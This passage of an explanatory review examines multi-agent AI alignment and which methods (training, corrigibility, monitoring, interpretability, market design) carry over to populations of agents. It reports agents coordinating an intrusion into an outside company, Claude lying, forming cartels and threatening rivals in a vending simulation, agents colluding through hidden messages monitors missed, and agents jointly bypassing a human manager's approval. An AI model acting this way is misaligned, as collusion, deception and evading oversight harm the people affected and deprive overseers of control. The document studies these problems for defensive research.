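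Anderson also describes a study by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on subliminal associations, where text influences the model that reads it without openly stating the idea. He thinks this would be much harder to filter or monitor, since a monitor that looks for suspicious messages might find nothing wrong.

Copies can also go wrong together without exchanging any messages. Anderson gives the example of a codebase or popular website that many agents use, where something that triggers bad behaviour in one copy may trigger it in all of them. For this to happen, the copies only need to react in the same way to the same thing at the same time. They don't need a goal that persists from one task to the next, which many arguments about dangerous AI assume. He concludes that a developer can't establish that its models are safe just by showing that they have no such goals.

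*Interactive Alignment* (2026) goes further, claiming that the reports of the July incident make a strong case for cultural evolution among the agents. It notes that the agents didn't make full copies of themselves, but that information and goals passed between separate runs through the board. The mailboxes fit cultural evolution fairly well, since one version died out and a later one spread. They are weaker evidence that misaligned goals evolved. Anderson suspects that groups like this will drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and tries harder to recruit others. But the July group remained focused on passing a test.

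### An experiment that would separate them

A simple formula shows why observing the incident can't settle the question. Let a be the probability that an agent would join an attack without hearing from its peers, and let s be the probability that any one message from a peer persuades it. If the messages work independently, the probability that it joins after reading k of them is

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s)ᵏ

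If a is 0.67 and s is 0, the agents have a strong disposition to join and their peers have no influence, so 67% of them join. If a is 0.05 and s is 0.1, 67% also join after reading ten messages. Someone who sees only agents that have read ten messages can't tell the two cases apart. Among agents that have read none, 67% would join in the first case and 5% in the second.

An experiment therefore has to control what each agent reads. Researchers could place fresh copies of one model in a sealed simulation, give them all the same impossible task, and include a simulated outside company that they could attack. They would then divide the copies at random into four groups:

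- The first group gets only the task.
- The second also gets a neutral document with the facts that agents found on the board, including that a way into the company exists.
- The third gets the same facts in messages from peers that are taking part.
- The fourth gets them in messages from peers that refuse to.

If the first group attacks as often as the others, the disposition alone is enough. If the second and third groups attack about equally often, and more often than the first, the agents needed to know about the opportunity but didn't need encouragement. If the third group attacks much more often than the second, and the fourth much less often, the behaviour of peers has its own effect.

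The researchers could measure spread over time by passing these agents' messages to a new batch of copies and counting how many new participants each participant produces. The behaviour will grow if that number stays above one and die out if it stays below one. They could also show the messages to another developer's model to find out whether copies persuade each other more easily than they persuade a different model. Running every version with and without the usual safeguards would show how far the results apply to the models customers use.

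This would be hard to run on the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI deactivated it and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. A model may also behave differently if it detects that the company is simulated.

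## Which alignment methods carry over to populations

Retraining a model changes every copy that its developer controls, so a method made for one agent always has some effect on a population. The method carries over fully only if it gives the same protection when copies interact with each other, with rivals or with strangers' agents. None of the main methods does this reliably. Some would work with changes, and researchers have also proposed methods that act on the population directly.

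### Training

Training on human feedback or written principles carries over to populations if developers change it. The consultancy results for Opus 4.5 suggest that a better-trained model can make a better team. But a judge who compares two answers to a single prompt rewards the better reply, and has no reason to mark down an action that is harmless when one agent takes it but damaging when a thousand do.

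Measures meant to make agents safer can backfire in a group. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) studied safety instructions in the prompts of groups of agents in 16 languages and found that the instructions' effect could reverse depending on the language. The paper leaves open whether the effect of alignment from training would also reverse.

Agents can instead be trained in groups, often by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. But if each agent is rewarded only for its own result, groups often learn to defect, as the firms did in the two-firm race. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier results of this kind from small networks. It then describes training language models with a method that accounts for how an agent's moves affect what the other agent learns. In three two-player games,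 the trained agents earned more in total and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. The considerate AI in the race did worse, earning nothing against an obedient rival. However, the games had only two players, so the results may not carry over to populations.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) instead rewards a whole organisation of agents for its joint result. An agent that did nothing gets the same reward as one that solved the problem, so it is hard to tell which agents deserve credit. *Avalon-M1* doesn't try to divide the credit, and relies on large batches of attempts and several other techniques. As training went on, the agents reasoned more about each other and offered more help. This is good for teamwork, but agents can also help each other do harm, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

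Group training can also have side effects. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent was an important reason they deferred to their peers. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions could instead teach them to exaggerate what they did, or to disguise their work so that others can't take credit for it.

Agents behave differently when they compete. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two parts of Claude's training, one on running a business and one on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

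This is good evidence that a developer can change how agents treat each other by changing how it trains one model. It also shows that the right balance is hard to find, because agents that deal with strangers need to resist hostile ones. Adding an AI grader to punish bad behaviour may only teach agents to hide it, as happened when Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models.

### Corrigibility

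Agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together, at least when they accept correction because they are unsure what people want. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this.

One analysis starts from a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent is considering an action worth u to its human overseer, but it doesn't know what u is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer to approve or block the action. Agent and overseer both get u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. An overseer who never makes mistakes blocks every harmful action and approves every useful one, so the agent can't do better than waiting.

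Real overseers do make mistakes. In the model, they approve the action with probability

π(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where β measures how error-prone they are. At β = 1, the overseer approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then it waits exactly when

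|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent is therefore more willing to wait if it is less sure of its own judgement or trusts the overseer more. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts when μ is higher, and switches itself off when μ is lower.

Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and the same manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or cancel. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ and β still equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first. Both agents will receive the same profit, but they disagree about what it will be.

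| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent has cancelled, each agent prefers to ask (0.49 against 0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 asks, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Neither then has a reason to change, and the manager has lost control of both campaigns, even though both agents would have expected a higher profit if both had asked. This happens because an agent that asks gives the manager the option to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and launching removes that option.

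These agents are barely corrigible to begin with, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. But the same formulas imply that both agents launching is a stable outcome for any value between 0.3 and 0.5. The outcome also depends on how much the agents trust the manager. If β were 0.4, the manager would approve an action worth 1 about 92% of the time, and each agent would rather ask even if the other launched.

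Corrigibility carries over from single agents to groups when the agents' effects add together. If the two campaigns together earn the sum of what each would earn alone, the other campaign adds the same expected profit to each of an agent's options, so the agent makes the same choice it would make alone. This holds for any number of agents. The firm could therefore regain control by giving each campaign its own full budget, provided the campaigns didn't compete for the same customers.

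Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail if the value of two actions together differs slightly from the sum of their separate values. For example, if two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will no longer wait when the other agent acts. The same bonus makes no difference to an agent that expects between 0 and 0.35, so a small interaction only changes what agents do if they were already close to acting alone.

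The proof concerns idealised agents that choose at the same moment, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs. Communication would help in some cases. In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues describe two national AI systems that detect the same cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately, but one that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting is a stable outcome, and so is both acting, so a credible promise to wait could be enough to get both to wait. In the advertising game a promise wouldn't be enough, because agent 1 prefers to launch even if it knows that agent 2 will ask. The agents would first have to settle their disagreement about the campaigns.

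Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied a similar game in which both agents share the same beliefs. In one version, two industrial robots don't know which of two resources people want them to process, and the right choice for one robot doesn't depend on the other. Both defer to the human if they are unsure enough and think the human is rational enough. In another version, the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict. They may defer only some of the time, and over part of the range an agent defers more as the human becomes less rational. Trusting the overseer more helps in the advertising game, but it could sometimes make agents less corrigible.

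Another approach makes deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent separate scores for deference, keeping its off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and its task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference. The guarantee extends to agents that create further agents, so it could cover an agent's successors as well as the agent itself. Such an agent would presumably ask the manager in the advertising game too, whatever it thought of the other campaign. But the proof applies to agents with this design, and it would be hard to verify that training had given a language model such strict priorities.

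### Evaluation, monitoring and interpretability

Tests of a single agent do not predict how groups behave, as the sepsis task showed, yet developers still test groups very little. They report their tests of each new model in a system card. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that Vending Bench Arena was the only test with several agents in these cards, apart from some basic tests of group capability in the card for Claude Opus 5. This contest between vending businesses is unlikely to reveal how a thousand agents would organise themselves over several days, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

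Group tests have limits too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, discusses several of them. A single example is enough to show that an agent can do something, but no number of tests can show that it can't if it has a reason to hide the ability. Tests also go out of date, because releasing agents changes the environment they work in. A booking agent that passed its tests against a handful of rivals may be competing with dozens six months later.

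Monitoring carries over if the monitor can see the whole group. A monitor that reads each agent's work separately can miss a harm that the agents divide among themselves, because each part may look harmless by itself. A company can combine the records of all its own agents, but it usually can't see anyone else's. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may act too fast for human reviewers, and that their messages may drift into a shorthand people can't read. Developers could require a readable explanation with every message, but this would help only if the explanations were true.

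Interpretability also needs to cover several agents at once. Examining one model's internals may reveal that it is deceiving someone or tends to collude, but it can't reveal which other agents are involved or what combined effect the group's actions will have.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) presents HELIOS, which attaches a probe to each agent and combines the readings. A probe is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Combining the readings is hard because the investigator doesn't know which agents to suspect. Suppose a certain reading is twice as likely from a colluder as from an innocent agent. If the readings are independent, three such readings together are eight times as likely from three colluders as from three innocent agents. But 100 agents can form 161,700 trios, so many innocent trios will look suspicious by chance,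 and the detector has to allow for the number of combinations it searches.

These methods were tested on four open-weight models. In one task, the agents colluded through hidden messages that monitors reading the transcripts couldn't detect without a hint. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The score is the probability that the method ranks a guilty case above an innocent one, and 0.5 is chance.

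This is an impressive result, but the agents in that task were instructed to collude. The paper also tests collusion that arises without instructions, and recommends checking detectors on both kinds. The method needs access to the internals of every agent, which someone investigating rival firms may not get. It may also miss sellers that merely match each other's public prices, because their internals may not resemble those of agents with a secret agreement.

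### Limits on copying, sameness and contact

Population-level methods depend on who controls the agents. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can impose whatever rules it likes. When several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on the rules first. On the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, no authority can impose rules on everyone.

Rules about which agents people may copy or deploy affect selection, meaning which agents become more common. A company can also cap how many agents run at once and how much they spend. Reid and colleagues recommend such caps to contain rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Software can enforce a cap without a test of whether an agent is aligned.

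Rules that favour well-behaved models require judging which models behave well, as does targeted restoration after a shared failure. In Lo and Zhao's calculations, heavy penalties based on an imperfect test favoured systems that faked compliance. These calculations are the best evidence on such rules so far, but they use invented rates of copying.

Using varied models reduces the chance that every agent makes the same mistake. By the formula for correlated reviewers, lowering the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1 would mean that a group of any size could be worth up to ten independent reviewers instead of five. But models from different companies share many of their errors, and the study of more than 350 models measured this problem without testing a remedy. A company can choose varied models for its own agents, but it can't reliably check which models power the agents it meets on the open internet.

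Limiting communication between agents affects how they interact and how behaviour spreads among them. Inside one company, agents could exchange fixed forms instead of free text. For example, one AI agent at an insurer could send another a claim number, a date and an amount. This leaves less room for misunderstanding and persuasion. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Better coordination could therefore prevent many failures, but this figure doesn't show how many of them fixed forms would prevent.

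Cutting off a communication channel often isn't enough to stop agents from coordinating. OpenAI's agents made a message board out of software meant for something else, and pricing agents don't need a channel. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit way to communicate. Cutting contact also stops agents from sharing private facts or warning each other about a danger.

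### Reputation, sanctions and markets

Reputation makes cheating less rewarding because a dishonest agent loses future business if others can look up its past conduct. Better monitoring sustained cooperation in the two-firm race in a similar way. Reid and colleagues cite simulated investment games by Ren and colleagues, who propose reputation as a remedy when cooperation among language-model agents collapses.

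A reputation system only works if an agent can't escape its past by changing its name. One operator can create many identities that recommend each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. An agent may behave well for a long time and then cheat when the stakes are highest. Language models also tend to give praise too much weight when they pass on gossip. Reid and colleagues knew of no deployed reputation system that dealt with both this bias and false identities.

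Sanctions have a similar weakness, because dismissal means little to an agent that can return as a fresh copy. A penalty usually has to reach the agent's owner instead, and this can't always be done fairly. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that when people and agents act together with enough autonomy, no rule can assign all the responsibility for a harm without holding somebody responsible for more than they caused and could have known about. But a sanction can work without perfect blame. For example, a law could make owners pay even for harm they couldn't have foreseen, which might seem unfair to some of them but would still give them a reason to choose careful agents.

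Market design goes further and changes the choices that agents face. Suppose ten agents share a computer system, and each extra request costs each agent 1 in delays. If a request is worth 3 to the agent that makes it, that agent gains 2 after its own delay, but the group as a whole loses 7. If the agent must pay a fee of 9 per request, equal to the cost to the other nine agents, it will make only requests worth more than 10, the full cost to the group.

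In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents instead of one very capable system. Their central proposal is to place such agents in "sandbox economies", virtual markets with limited or no connection to the outside world. Market rules would govern the agents' transactions, alongside audits, reputation and human oversight.

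*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that economies of AI agents can arise by design or by accident, and can be sealed or open. It suggests that high-risk industries may need to test agents in a sealed economy first. A sealed economy contains accidents better, but its agents are less useful because they can't buy or sell anything outside it.

There is little evidence that market design works among AI agents. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. This shows why quotas or fees might be needed, but the evidence that such measures work comes mainly from human communities. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties can preserve a shared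 resource in these communities.

Reid and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which slow or pause all activity when total use passes a threshold, as stock exchanges do in a crash. They want the thresholds kept secret so that agents can't plan around them. A circuit breaker could stop a sudden collapse, but a slow drift in values probably wouldn't trigger it. Platforms would also have to cooperate, because no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several of them. It isn't clear who would be legally responsible for the interruption.

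Markets can also favour whoever is already ahead. More capable agents get better deals from other agents, and their owners could spend the profits on computing power that makes the agents even more capable. A market designer might therefore need taxes or ceilings as well as fees.

### Tests of whole groups

Testing AI systems as a group can reveal harmful interaction, spread or selection before the group has any power to cause damage. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says a Gradient Institute report recommended testing in stages, from controlled simulations to closely monitored pilot projects.

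A company can already test groups of its own agents, as the comparisons of teams with lone agents showed. Most of these tests kept each group's membership fixed, so they couldn't detect selection. To look for it, a developer would have to let successful agents multiply over many rounds and check whether the survivors behaved worse than the original agents.

Testing across companies is harder, because no company can accurately simulate another company's agents. Reid and colleagues propose a shared arena where several organisations enter their agents for long periods and every organisation sees the results. Researchers are still working out how to build one. The arena would have to resemble real markets closely, or agents might learn to behave well only inside it.

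### Whether these methods need aligned agents

Someone who wants to align individual agents first could object that none of this works without aligned agents. AI monitors have to be trustworthy, and a reputation system needs honest reports. Agents could also take over the systems meant to check them, and they already write many of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute showing that, for one common type of tool server, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

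Monitors and reputation systems depend on goodwill among the agents, but a spending cap works without it. If a bank refuses any payment above a limit, the limit holds even for an agent that tries to spend more. Fees and quotas are also designed for selfish participants, which is why economists study them.

A cap does need enforcement that the agent can't defeat, and the July break-in showed that agents can sometimes get past technical barriers. Reid and colleagues recommend containment tests, in which experts play the model and try to escape its restrictions. These tests are most informative when the experts are at least as good at escaping as the model, and models may eventually surpass them.

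Population-level methods can make up for some misalignment in agents that are too weak to defeat them. As agents become more capable, these methods depend more on the agents' alignment, and most of all on their corrigibility, because a circuit breaker is much more dependable if agents don't try to disable it. Alignment can also depend on population-level methods. In the advertising game, separate budgets would keep both agents under the manager's control without changing either agent.

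### The methods compared

| Method | What it acts on | Verdict | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback or principles | The weights of every copy | Carries over if changed | Cartels in Vending Bench Arena ended after a change in training (Anderson) |
| Corrigibility | One agent's response to correction | Fails in some groups; composes when effects add up | Proof for idealised agents (Agrawal and colleagues) |
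| Evaluation of lone agents | A sample of one agent's behaviour | Fails as a test of groups | Sepsis task (Srinivasan and colleagues) |
| Monitoring | Records of what agents do | Carries over if it covers the whole group | Mainly the argument that a divided harm can look innocent |
| Interpretability | A model's internal activity | Carries over if it combines several agents | HELIOS on four open-weight models |
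| Rules on copying and deployment | Selection | Plausible where someone can enforce them | Calculations with invented rates (Lo and Zhao) |
| Varied models | Shared errors | Helps somewhat | Study of errors in over 350 models; no trial of the remedy |
| Limits on communication | Interaction and spread | Helps, but doesn't stop silent collusion | German petrol prices (Reid and colleagues) |
| Reputation and sanctions | Gains from cheating | Needs lasting identities or liable owners | Simulated investment games |
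| Market design | Incentives | Promising, with little testing on AI agents | GovSim and human commons; proposal by Tomašev and colleagues |
| Tests of whole groups | The group's joint behaviour | Practical within one company | Comparisons of teams and lone agents (Shen and colleagues) |
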